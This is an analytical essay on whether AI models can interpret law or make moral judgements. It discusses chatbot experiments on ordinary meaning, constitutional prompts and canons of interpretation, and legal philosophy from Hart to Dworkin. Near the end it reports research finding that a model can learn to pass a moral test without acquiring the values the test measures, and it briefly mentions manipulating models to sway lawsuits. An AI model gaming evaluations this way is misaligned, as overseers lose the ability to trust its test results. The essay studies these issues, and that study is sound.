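In March 2025, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman put Newsom's trampoline question to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 ten times each for their paper *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini leaned towards no all ten times, and nine of its answers said that an in-ground trampoline is "generally not considered" landscaping. Gemini had replaced Bard three months before Newsom published his opinion, so a judge who followed his procedure with Gemini might have reported a different result.

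The two models gave different answers, even though each was consistent and so passed Newsom's test of a common core. Snell's lawyer could therefore have cited one model and the insurer's lawyer the other.

Nielsen and colleagues also repeated the robbery question and found the same core meaning that Newsom had, even with 100 answers per model. Their printed answers differ in a way that Newsom did not discuss. All ten Gemini answers included the condition that the restraint be against the person's will, and none of the ten GPT-4 answers did. This difference is irrelevant for a cashier held at gunpoint, but it could decide a case about a hospital patient who had agreed to be strapped down.

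Small changes in the question can matter as much as the choice of model. Grimmelmann and colleagues re-examined examples that supporters of the method had published, and report that minor changes to the model, its settings or its input often produced answers that would change who won the case. Jonathan Choi reaches a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper whose title calls off-the-shelf models "unreliable judges". All this work used models that companies have since replaced. Newer models may well agree with each other more often, but they could still be wrong about how people speak.

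Grimmelmann and colleagues distinguish whether a model's answers are repeatable from whether they measure ordinary meaning. They imagine a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. Even with a huge sample and perfectly repeatable results, it would measure opinion instead of temperature. Likewise, a model's predictions are evidence of ordinary meaning only if they match what the relevant speakers would say, and repetition cannot establish that. Brandon Waldon and colleagues, whom they quote, argue that treating models as authorities on ordinary meaning rests on "fundamental myths about how these tools work".

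A chatbot's answers probably differ somewhat from how people ordinarily use a word. Newsom lists professional websites and advertisements among the places where "landscaping" would appear in a model's training data, and a company that sells trampolines has a motive to call installing them landscaping. Developers also filter the text before training and later train the model to be helpful, so a chatbot's reply is not a tally of how people use a word. Newsom saw little reason to fear that writers would choose their words to skew a model, but Justin Curl and colleagues warned in Lawfare in 2025 that someone could deliberately manipulate models to influence an important lawsuit.

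Nielsen and colleagues speculate that judges may also consult models when the answers are least reliable. Newsom's account fits this, since he turned to ChatGPT only after hours of work on "landscaping" had left him stuck. A judge has no need to ask in an easy case, and in the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested, where professional judges had disagreed, models often contradicted themselves. A judge who sees a single confident answer to such a question may also give it too much weight, as people do with the first figure they hear in a negotiation.

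Nielsen and colleagues partly blame the chat window, which shows one answer from one model and makes comparison tedious. They recommend ChainForge, a free program that sends many versions of a question to several models at once and saves the results. With it, Newsom could easily have asked the trampoline question many times, on Gemini as well, before he published, though nobody can now know what answers he would have got. The technique may be most useful for finding disagreement between models, which is a sign that a text is ambiguous, even if agreement is poor evidence that a reading is correct.

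Newsom's proposal has had some influence. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a District of Columbia case, a dissenting judge cited him and included answers from ChatGPT, while a concurring judge raised concerns about security, privacy, reliability and bias. Practising lawyers continue to debate the issue, and Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) examines whether courts can use models to define the words of insurance policies.

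### One constitutional question, two prompts

Even a model that identified ordinary meaning perfectly would not settle many constitutional cases, because judges disagree about whether ordinary meaning, past or present, should decide them. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue that a model can only move judgement to other steps, such as choosing the model or wording the question, and cannot remove it. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment".

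Their simplest example is the Third Amendment, which forbids housing soldiers in a private home in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked whether it also stops a state governor from moving in uninvited. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from the government. Lawyers would recognise ChatGPT's approach as keeping to the words and Claude's as following their purpose. Neither model was told which approach to use, so each in effect chose one, and a judge who consulted only one model might not have noticed that there was a choice.

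The prompt can also determine the choice. Coan and Surden gave ChatGPT and Claude the issues in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 Supreme Court case on whether Mississippi could ban most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. The Constitution does not mention abortion, but the Court's earlier rulings had protected it.

When prompted only for a decision, both models followed the earlier rulings and upheld abortion rights, so Mississippi would lose. Another prompt included an instruction to apply originalism, the view that a constitutional provision keeps the meaning it had at its adoption. An originalist asks what the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of liberty covered in 1868 and gives less weight to what the Court said a century later. With this prompt, both models overruled the earlier rulings, so Mississippi would win.

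The text of the Constitution, the dispute and the models were the same both times, so the winner depended on one instruction. The Constitution contains no rule for choosing that instruction. When the first prompt named no method, the models relied on precedent, which is also a method, so that prompt was not neutral. The same thing happened with affirmative action in university admissions. Both models also consistently changed their answers when Coan and Surden replied with standard counterarguments, so the result could also depend on who argued last.

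The user must also decide which sources are relevant before the model interprets them. Lawyers have long disputed whether a court should read a contract on its own or consider outside evidence of what the parties meant. Arbel and Hoffman want to give models sworn statements and other documents, so they side with those who would consider outside evidence.

Coan and Surden do not conclude that courts should avoid AI. Human judges make the same choices, often without stating them, and models can help with research, with testing an argument and perhaps eventually with routine questions. Their "law" also leaves room for a reply that they do not pursue, which is that moving a judgement can improve it. A legislature or a supreme court could specify the model, the method and the wording of the prompt before any dispute arose, so that nobody chose them with a particular party in mind. That would resemble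 replacing a standard with a rule and, like a rule, it would fit some cases badly. It would also require agreement on a method, which judges have never reached, partly because they dispute whether the choice of method is a moral one, as the philosophers Hart and Ronald Dworkin did.

### Fixing the method in advance

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by computer scientists and a legal scholar that shows how much a fixed method could achieve. The experiment uses rules from Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wrote to guide its model's behaviour, rather than statutes. Developers use such rules in training by having a model judge which answers comply, so a rule that models interpret differently produces an inconsistent signal.

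He and colleagues turned 56 of the principles into rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five freely available models then judged whether chatbot replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85 per cent for two rules, one requiring a reply to recognise a right to universal equality and the other requiring it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

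He et al. tried two remedies borrowed from law. One used canons of interpretation, the conventional guides courts follow when reading a text. They wrote 12 canons as instructions for the models, including a narrow reading that keeps to the words, a broad reading that follows the purpose, and ten more specific ones. They tested the five rules that had caused the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations, giving all five models the same canon each time. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no canon. How much the canons helped varied, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

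The other remedy was to rewrite the rule, as an agency might clarify a vague statute. One model applied each of the 12 canons in turn, acting as 12 interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for versions on which the interpreters agreed more. In one variant, they trained the smaller model with a penalty for straying far from the original text.

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of interpreters who give each verdict. For a yes-or-no verdict, H is 0 when all agree and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among 12 gives about 0.41. The table shows average entropy over 5,000 conversations the researchers had kept out of the rewriting. The rules in the table are shortened.

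| Original rule | Before | Rewritten rule | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and related rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates them | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
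| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by at least 70 per cent for every rule. He and colleagues asked seven people to compare the old and new versions, and for the rewrites in the table, most saw no substantial change in meaning. But they acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not be the one its author intended. A court could adopt the first remedy by fixing a canon in advance, but it cannot rewrite a statute, so only lawmakers could adopt the more effective one.

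The torture rule did change, though. Under the original, a strict reader could fail a reply about a pasta recipe because it does not oppose torture, while a reader who looked to the rule's purpose would pass it. Cases like this probably explain some of the disagreement in the first experiment too, since few everyday conversations involve universal equality. The new wording solves the problem because a pasta recipe does not condone torture. But it also removes the duty to oppose torture, so a chatbot that described a torturer's methods in a neutral tone might comply with the new rule and break the old one. The rule's author should decide whether a chatbot ought to speak out against torture, and the 12 interpreters can agree on how to apply the new wording without considering that question.

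## Does deciding what the law is require moral judgement?

Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether judges can work out what a rule requires without asking whether it is a good one. If they can, a machine with no moral judgement might still state the law correctly. Otherwise, it would have to make moral judgements, which Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, thinks may be the last barrier to handing legal interpretation to computers. Resolving this dispute would only partly settle whether a machine could replace judges, because even philosophers who think morality plays no part in determining what the law is generally accept that judges need moral judgement to decide hard cases.

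### The stolen aeroplane

Hart was a legal positivist. Positivists hold that social facts, such as what a legislature enacted and which rules officials accept, determine what the law is. On this view, a law can be valid but unjust, like the laws that gave masters rights over their slaves. Hart also held that a word has a settled core of meaning surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful cases. One of these cases reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1931, when the Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a federal statute that made it a crime to take a stolen vehicle across state lines.

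Hart describes several mechanical ways to decide such a case, all of which ignore the consequences. A judge can use the meaning the word suggests to ordinary people, or the meaning it has in another area of law. The judge can also list features of a typical vehicle, such as running on land, carrying a person and moving under its own power, and require all of them in every case. Under that test, an electric toy car is a vehicle and a bicycle is not.

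Judge Newsom consulted chatbots to find the ordinary meaning. Hart accepted that there can be a reason to prefer that meaning, since it may be fairer to read a criminal statute as an ordinary person would. The Supreme Court gave roughly this reason when it held that the statute did not cover aeroplanes. But Hart called the preference a social policy, and possibly a bad one. A court that relied on a model's account of ordinary meaning would be following the same policy, which someone would still have to defend.

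Critics argued that if judges settle doubtful cases by what the law ought to be, law and morals cannot be separate. Hart answered that "ought" implies some standard, but not necessarily a moral one. For example, a judge in Nazi Germany who chose the sentence that would best terrorise the public would also be deciding what ought to be done. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) explains that Hart also thought realists exaggerated how often the law is unclear, since most laws are clear enough for people to follow without much trouble.

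If Hart is right, an AI judge could handle most cases without moral judgement. In a doubtful case it would need an aim to guide its choice, and a legislature could supply one. If the park authority told a model that its ban on vehicles was meant to keep the park quiet, the model could let in bicycles and keep out motorbikes. The authority would have made the moral judgement when it decided which aims the ban should serve.

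### Asleep in the station

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that Hart was wrong even about the core of a rule. As Frederick Schauer (2008) explains, Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of individual words fixes that core. Fuller replied that some cases seem easy only because everyone can already see what the rule is for.

Fuller imagined a statute that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was waiting at 3 a.m. for a late train, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but had not yet fallen asleep. Although only the passenger was asleep, Fuller thought a judge could release him, fine the other man and still be faithful to the law.

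A model given only the ordinary meaning of "sleep" would judge both men wrongly. Given the whole statute and the facts, a current model would probably notice the problem. Fuller also gave the unfinished sentence "All improvements must be promptly reported to", in which the meaning of "improvements" depends on whether the report goes to the head nurse or a town planning authority. Language models routinely handle that kind of context. Fuller's argument is therefore a stronger objection to asking a model for definitions than to giving it the details of a case.

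The argument also doesn't show that a judge has to make a moral judgement. Someone can see that the station statute is meant to keep tramps off the benches and still think it heartless. Finding a law's purpose may only require describing what its makers wanted. Finding the purpose is harder when a law could have more than one. Fuller mentions that a ban on vehicles might protect a park's quiet or the safety of people walking there. An electric bicycle is quiet but can injure someone, so the ruling depends on which purpose matters more, and the park authority may never have considered that.

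### The heir who murdered his grandfather

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further than Fuller and argued that judges cannot state the law in a hard case without moral judgement. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Francis Palmer had left most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Elmer, then 16, feared that his grandfather would change the will and poisoned him in 1882. He served only four years for second-degree murder, and Francis's two daughters sued to stop him from inheriting.

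Writing for the majority in *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Earl conceded that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave Elmer the property. But he argued that lawmakers could never have intended this. He compared the case to a Bologna law that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets but did not apply to a barber who opened a vein there. Earl also relied on maxims of the common law, the law that courts build up through their rulings. One was that nobody may profit from their own wrong.

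Judge Gray dissented, though he would have liked to agree. He thought the case did not lie "within the domain of conscience", according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*. The legislature had set out exactly how someone could revoke a will, and the courts had no power to add to the list. In his view, the majority was writing a new will for a dead man and adding to a punishment that Elmer had already served.

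Dworkin pointed out that both judges claimed to be stating the law. Earl argued that the law itself denied Elmer the farm, not that the court should override the law. The judges also agreed on what the legislature had enacted, so that fact could not settle their dispute. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), Dworkin argued that the maxim about profiting from a wrong was a legal principle. Unlike a rule, a principle is a reason that other reasons may outweigh. The law lets some wrongdoers profit. For example, a person who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough can gain a right to cross it. A judge therefore has to decide how much the principle should count in each case.

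Dworkin turned this into a general theory in *Law's Empire* (1986). He argued that the law is whatever follows from the reading of past decisions that best fits and justifies them. A reading fits if it accounts for most of what courts and legislatures have done, and it justifies those decisions if it shows them in a good moral light. Dworkin compared judges to novelists who each add a chapter to the same book, and who must continue the story so far while making it the best novel it can be.

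Dworkin's test case was *McLoughlin v. O'Brian*, an English case about a woman who suffered severe shock after seeing her family in hospital, injured in a car crash. She had been at home when it happened. Earlier courts had compensated people who saw such an accident or came upon the scene soon afterwards. He thought that at least two readings fitted those rulings. Under one, careless drivers must pay for all the emotional harm they could reasonably foresee. The other makes an exception where the cost would be ruinous and out of proportion to their fault. To choose between them, a judge has to ask which is fairer.

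An AI judge might do the first part of the job Dworkin gives judges very well, since a model can compare a proposed reading with far more rulings than a person could. But if Dworkin is right, it could not state the law in *McLoughlin* until it had decided what careless drivers owe the people they hurt. So a court could not ask the model for the law and leave the morality to a human judge, because the model's answer would already depend on a moral choice.

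### Law without morality

Joseph Raz, an exclusive positivist, held that morality never helps determine what the law is. His argument starts from what authority is for. Suppose two people who cannot agree on a fair price ask an arbitrator to set one. The arbitrator's ruling is useful only if they can find out what it is without arguing about fairness again. Raz thought the same was true of law, which claims authority over people who disagree about morals, so those people must be able to identify the law from its sources, such as statutes and court rulings, without first settling their disagreement.

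Judges may still need morality to decide cases. Raz accepted that the sources often run out, and that judges then have to make new law on moral and other grounds. Earlier positivists had accepted this too. According to Hart, the nineteenth-century positivist John Austin thought judges could not avoid making law, and complained that they did it too timidly.

Raz's followers could therefore defend the result in *Riggs* by saying that the statutes gave Elmer the farm and that Earl's court used its power to change the law. Dworkin would say that Elmer never had a right to the farm. The difference matters to Elmer because, on the positivist account, he lost property under a rule that the court made after the murder. But on both accounts Earl had to decide whether a murderer should inherit, and the philosophers disagree only about whether he did so while working out what the law was or afterwards.

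An exclusive positivist could have a model report what the sources require and flag the cases in which they give no answer, which a judge would then decide. *Riggs* shows a weakness in this plan. The statutes did give an answer, and the case was hard only because that answer was repugnant. A model that flagged only gaps and ambiguities would have found none and awarded Elmer the farm. To catch such cases, it would also have to flag results that people would find outrageous. Current models could probably predict many of these, but somebody would have to decide how outrageous a result must be before a judge sees it.

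### "Reasonable" and "cruel"

Some laws use moral words, which might seem to prove Dworkin right. The U.S. Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and negligence law requires "reasonable" care. Inclusive positivists say that morality can become part of the law if lawmakers put it there. Raz disagreed, and compared such laws to rules that require a court to apply foreign law. Wyoming's rule required the court to apply Kansas law in the car accident case, but that did not make the Kansas cap part of Wyoming's law. Similarly, the word "cruel" may require judges to apply a moral standard that lies outside the law. On either view, a judge has to decide whether a punishment is cruel.

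A court that treated the meaning of words like "cruel" as a question of fact would still have to make a judgement. A model might be good at answering what most people think is cruel, or what people thought was cruel when the provision was adopted, but the court would have to choose which question to ask. Coan and Surden made a similar argument about choosing between methods of constitutional interpretation.

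Courts have also gone beyond the facts when deciding what the law requires. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether states could execute people for crimes committed before age 18. It counted 30 states that did not allow this, which an AI model could have done, and then also used its own judgement before ruling that the punishment was unconstitutional.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) did something similar for "reasonable". Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about if the boats had carried working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A model that equated reasonable care with common practice would have cleared the owners.

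### Rulings that become law

Other shipowners could also learn from Hand's ruling what to expect from the courts. In common-law countries such as England, India and the United States, precedents can bind later courts, so a judge who decides a new point makes law for everyone. In France and Germany, past rulings carry weight but do not bind in this way. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues argue in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2024) that courts should not automate judges, because judges make law. They are less worried about automating lawyers, whose arguments change the law only if a judge accepts them.

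One reason Valvoda and colleagues gave is that models trained on past rulings cannot adapt the law to changing needs. This objection is weaker now, because current models are trained on far more than case law and could easily write an opinion like Earl's for a case with no precedent. Valvoda and colleagues also objected that models could not give reasons. Models now produce lengthy reasons for their answers, though these may not be how they reached them.

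Other objections apply even to an excellent model. Valvoda and colleagues cite a count of 3,174 judicial posts in England, and judges who work separately can check one another. If every court used the same system, whoever controlled it would have great power over the law. A fast system could also apply a bad precedent in many cases before anyone could challenge it.

One compromise they discuss is to automate the lower courts and keep human judges on appeal, where courts develop most new precedent. This would suit a positivist, who can treat applying the law and making it as separate jobs. But two lower courts ruled for Elmer Palmer, and he lost only because his aunts kept appealing. People who cannot afford an appeal would have to accept the machine's reading of the statute.

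### Can a model check a judge?

Huan Zheng's *The Epistemological Dilemma of Algorithmic Justice* (Law and Philosophy, 2026) calls the project of making law computable a category error, because it treats law as a kind of thing that it is not. Zheng draws on Hart, Dworkin and the realists to argue that law is an open system, which depends on the purposes behind its language, on moral commitment and on social context. AI systems either follow rigid rules or imitate legal writing by calculating probabilities, and Zheng argues that neither process is compatible with legal reasoning.

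Zheng also argues that when a model invents a precedent, the fault is more than technical. On this view, the model has no intentions, so it cannot take part in the communication with citizens that democratic legitimacy requires. Courts that replaced judges with AI would also lose practical wisdom and an understanding of the society they serve. Zheng would have human judges use AI only as something to test their own thinking against.

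Hart's work supports only part of this argument. He thought that most laws apply clearly, and GPT-5 made no mistakes in the car accident case. The openness of law is a good reason to think nobody could write a complete set of rules for deciding cases, but a language model does not need one. The point about legitimacy is harder to answer, because it would apply even if a model's rulings were excellent. But it is an objection to giving a machine authority, and does not settle how much of a judge's reasoning a machine could reproduce.

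Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, thinks a machine could reproduce enough of this moral judgement to be useful. Caputo argues that judges and language models do similar work, since both extend patterns in past material to new situations. People often suspect that judges choose the result they want and find legal reasons afterwards. To test this, a court could train a model on the precedents behind a ruling and on related areas of law, then use it to check whether the ruling plausibly follows from them. The public would agree beforehand on the principles that guide the model, without knowing whom they would favour. In another version, a program trained on past cases would predict whether someone would be found liable, and a court would compare that prediction with the judge's decision.

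Such a check mostly measures what Dworkin called fit. It could usefully expose a ruling that no sensible reading of the precedents supports. In *McLoughlin*, though, both readings should pass, and the judge would still have to choose between them. Dworkin conceded that judges make such choices partly by "feel or instinct", as Caputo notes, so there is no agreed method for a model to check. Caputo suggests that models could learn how a society applies its values from many human decisions. Such a model would at least show whether a judge's values were unusual.

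Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's ruling would come from correlations in legal texts, not from the kind of reasons a valid ruling needs. This objection is serious against an AI judge but weaker against Caputo's check, because the human judge would still give the reasons. Caputo recognises that the obvious next step is to let the model decide, and says only that there may be "representational or humanistic reasons" to keep people as judges.

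The check would also have to allow for changes in the law, as Caputo recognises. In 1889 the precedents relevant to Elmer Palmer's case conflicted. The U.S. Supreme Court had said that a murderer could not collect on the victim's life insurance, but a North Carolina court had let a woman keep her widow's share after she helped to plan her husband's murder. Most American courts at first rejected *Riggs*, so a model trained on their rulings might have marked Earl's decision as a mistake, while a model trained today would treat it as settled law. A court that used such a check would therefore need to let judges overrule it when they thought the precedents were wrong.

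## Can a machine make a moral judgement?

People who deny that a machine can make moral judgements may mean that its moral answers are bad, that its answers are good but it reaches them without judging anything, or that it cannot bear responsibility for them. Experiments mostly test the quality of the answers, which is now often good but can change with the wording of the question. The other two objections are philosophical and would apply even if nobody could fault a model's rulings. No argument so far shows that machines can never judge, but better technology would do little to answer the objection about responsibility.

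### An argument in three premises

In *Artificial Wisdom?*, the law professor Joshua Davis (2019) gives one of the fullest arguments that computers cannot do some legal interpretation. He assumes that they will eventually describe the world, predict events and write persuasive arguments far better than people. He argues that they might still be unable to replace judges, because legal practice sometimes requires moral judgement, moral judgement requires a first-person point of view, and computers cannot have one. He presents this as the beginnings of an argument rather than a proof.

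The premise that legal practice sometimes requires moral judgement is the most secure, since even philosophers who keep morality out of the law accept that judges need it to decide some cases. Davis adds that whether someone needs moral judgement depends on why they are reading the law. Suppose a driverless car must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve off a cliff and kill its passenger, and the manufacturer asks a lawyer how to program it. If the company only wants to know what courts would make it pay, a prediction is enough, and a computer may soon predict better than the lawyer. But if the company believes it has a moral duty to obey the law, and the law is unsettled, the lawyer has to choose between possible readings, which Davis thinks takes moral judgement. Judges are in much the same position, because their job is to decide what the law requires rather than predict it.

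A computer could try to avoid the problem by always choosing the reading that most judges would adopt. Davis replies that this policy is itself a moral choice, and may be a bad one if judges share a prejudice. But the premise only covers cases in which the law is unsettled or calls for an evaluation, so it gives no reason to stop a computer from handling speeding fines.

Davis then argues that moral judgement needs a point of view, whatever the nature of moral claims. If they only express what people want, they require someone who has wants. If some of them are true whatever anyone wants, then on many accounts no scientific instrument can detect that truth, and only a conscious mind can recognise it. He does not conclude that morality is a matter of opinion, since there may be right answers that only a being with experiences can see. He acknowledges an exception for philosophers who think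 moral facts are a kind of natural fact.

This premise is more doubtful. Even if nothing would matter without conscious beings, it doesn't follow that only a conscious being can work out what matters to them. A colour-blind chemist can identify a red dye with an instrument, once other people have said which dyes are red. A machine might similarly learn to recognise cruelty from people who have felt it. Davis answers that such a machine relies on human perceptions instead of its own. It may go wrong when values change, when a situation is new, or when the people it learned from were mistaken. If machines replaced every judge, they would also run out of recent human rulings to learn from. These are serious problems with the machine's reliability, which experiments can test, but they don't show that it needs experiences. Human judges also learn much of their morality from others, and regularly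 rule on hardships they have never felt.

Davis argues that computers lack a point of view. He notes that science seems able to explain everything a computer does, but has not explained consciousness, free will or the sense of being a single self. He also discusses the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions and receive answers that would fool a native speaker, yet the person inside understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer could likewise produce the right symbols without understanding anything.

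But a brain is also a physical system, and nobody who inspected its cells one by one would find understanding there either. If having a physical explanation rules out having a point of view, people may not have one, and if it doesn't, computers might. Davis accepts that nobody knows what makes a brain conscious. He also points out that Searle claimed only that imitating a mind isn't enough to have one, not that a computer could never become conscious.

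The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that human consciousness is a kind of illusion, which would make its absence from computers less important. Davis objects that an illusion needs somebody to experience it. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, replies instead that people at least live inside the illusion, treat reasons as their own and accept blame, whereas AI systems do not claim to do so. But a developer could easily train a model to make that claim, so the claim would prove nothing.

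The conclusion needs all three premises. If each is independently 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51 per cent. The premises about the point of view are each less than 80 per cent likely, so the argument gives a reason to doubt AI judges but falls well short of establishing a limit.

### Can a machine learn what is right?

Another objection, which does not depend on consciousness, rests on David Hume's eighteenth-century observation that statements about what is the case do not, on their own, imply anything about what ought to be. Davis pictures facts and values as two perpendicular lines, so that a machine could travel any distance along one without moving along the other. Past rulings are facts about what judges did. Most American courts at first rejected *Riggs v. Palmer*, which barred an heir who had murdered his grandfather from inheriting,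 but that does not show that murderers ought to inherit.

Davis gives the example of a company where women are sexually harassed and perform worse as a result. A program that predicts performance from the company's records would correctly forecast that women there will do worse than men. If the company used the forecast to decide whom to hire, it would be punishing women for the way it had treated them. The program could not determine from the records alone that this was wrong.

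Hume's point applies equally to people, though, because nobody works out right and wrong from facts alone. Children learn values from the adults who raise them and later revise those values by argument. A language model also gets its values from people. Its training text includes moral arguments, such as criticism of discriminatory employers and unjust rulings, and its developers then reward some answers over others. A current model would probably generate objections to the hiring program, without having to derive an "ought" from an "is". The values it inherited may be the wrong ones, and by choosing which answers to reward, its developers have in effect made moral judgements for every court that uses it.

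Other critics hold that nobody can write moral knowledge down as rules. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another, so any list of principles can give the wrong answer. Davis gives the example of a driverless car that follows an apparently harmless rule, to save as many lives as possible on average. A drunk driver has swerved into its path, and a child is crossing the street. If the car protects the child, the child has a 55 per cent chance of surviving and the drunk driver has a 5 per cent chance, so the expected number of survivors is 0.6. If it protects the drunk driver, he has a 95 per cent chance and the child has a 5 per cent chance, so the expected number is 1.0. Under the rule, the car therefore sacrifices the child, which Davis thinks may be wrong because the drunk driver is to blame for the danger.

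Programmers could not look up a better theory, because philosophers disagree about which is right. In a 2009 survey that Davis cites, 26 per cent of philosophers favoured theories based on duties, 24 per cent favoured those based on consequences, 18 per cent favoured those based on character, and 32 per cent favoured something else.

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) objects to autonomous weapons on the ground that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules. This objection is strong against programs that follow hand-written rules, but much weaker against language models, which learn mostly from examples, as people do, and can respond to details that no one thought to put in a rule. Some of the difficulty remains, because developers still write principles to guide training, and a study by He and colleagues found that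 models often give conflicting answers about what such principles require.

Judges' rulings reflect caution, habit and prejudice as well as morality, and Davis doubts that a machine learning from them could pick out the moral part without already being able to make moral judgements. People who learn from flawed examples face the same difficulty, but they can compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and use each to correct the other, a method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Davis thinks people would have to give a machine the principles, the intuitions about cases and the rules for reconciling them. A language model's training text arguably contains all three, and researchers can test whether the model combines them well.

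### How good are the answers?

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that courts should judge a machine by what it produces and ignore how it works. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten human judges would write opinions in ten cases, and ten experts would rate the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program would be good enough for the job if it did at least as well as the average person whom a court might otherwise appoint. For a seat on the Supreme Court, that means an experienced and respected appeal judge.

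Volokh would have a panel of experts rate the opinions by how persuasive they are. He argues that if an opinion persuades the panel, the panel has concluded that its result is correct. He reasons that software able to write a winning argument for either side could write an opinion for each possible result and issue the most persuasive one. He would begin with software that drafts opinions for judges, and let it decide cases only once judges were consistently adopting its drafts. He would test fact-finding differently. He thinks the serious worries are practical, especially hacking.

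The contest's advantages are that experts cannot mark an opinion down because a machine wrote it, and that the machine faces no higher standard than people do. Passing would answer most complaints about the quality of a program's opinions, at least for the kinds of case tested. But a persuasive opinion can reach the wrong result. The better a program is at arguing for either side, the less the panel learns from being persuaded by the one opinion it sees. The panel would learn more from reading the program's best opinion for each side. The experts' own values also limit the contest, because a panel that shares a prejudice may be persuaded by an opinion that reflects it.

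In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on moral advice, comparing GPT-4o with The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in The New York Times. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The raters were ordinary readers, not the experts Volokh has in mind, and they may have been rewarding a clear and sympathetic style. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models' moral answers are generally bad.

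However, the answers can depend on how the question is worded. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put the same dilemmas to several chatbots and to samples of Americans. The chatbots favoured doing nothing more than people did, and most of them, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no". A chatbot biased towards "no" may give that answer both to a user who asks whether to report a colleague and to one who asks whether to keep quiet. The biases seem to come largely from the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to remove them. Until they do, the phrasing of a question could give a litigant an advantage.

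Chiu and colleagues (2025) graded models' moral reasoning as well as their conclusions in *MoReBench*, a test with 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid. A model's results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it did on this test. This fits the view that facts and values are separate, but it only shows that the skills are distinct, and a model can have both. Legal cases also require weighing morality against the written law, and the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments did this far more rigidly than people did.

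A court most needs to know whether a model's values hold in unfamiliar situations, since hard cases are often ones that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports some encouraging results from older Claude models. After a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in tests using fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is a different task from behaving well. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a model can apparently learn to pass a moral test without acquiring the values it is meant to measure.

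Jack Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also from Anthropic. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So a court should not infer from a model's good record in contract disputes that it would rule well on whether a new punishment is cruel. This is close to Davis's fear about machines that learn morality second-hand, but it concerns current training methods rather than an inherent limit of machines.

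### Good answers without judgement

Even if a later model passed the contest and kept its values in every new case, some philosophers would deny that it was judging. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with symbols and data, at which computers excel. Judgement also requires a commitment to the world that the symbols describe. A person who judges knows that the case file is not the defendant, cares whether the file is true, and takes responsibility for getting the case right. Smith did not expect any existing approach to AI to produce judgement.

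Part of the distinction should be visible in behaviour. A system that cannot distinguish the case file from the facts it describes should do badly when the file is wrong, so researchers could test whether a model flags an impossible witness statement or asks for missing evidence. Caring is harder to test. A model has nothing at stake in a ruling, but a good judge also has no stake in who wins. Smith's defenders could answer that the judge still cares about being right. The dispute about consciousness then returns as the question of whether a model trained to find right answers cares about them or only behaves as if it did.

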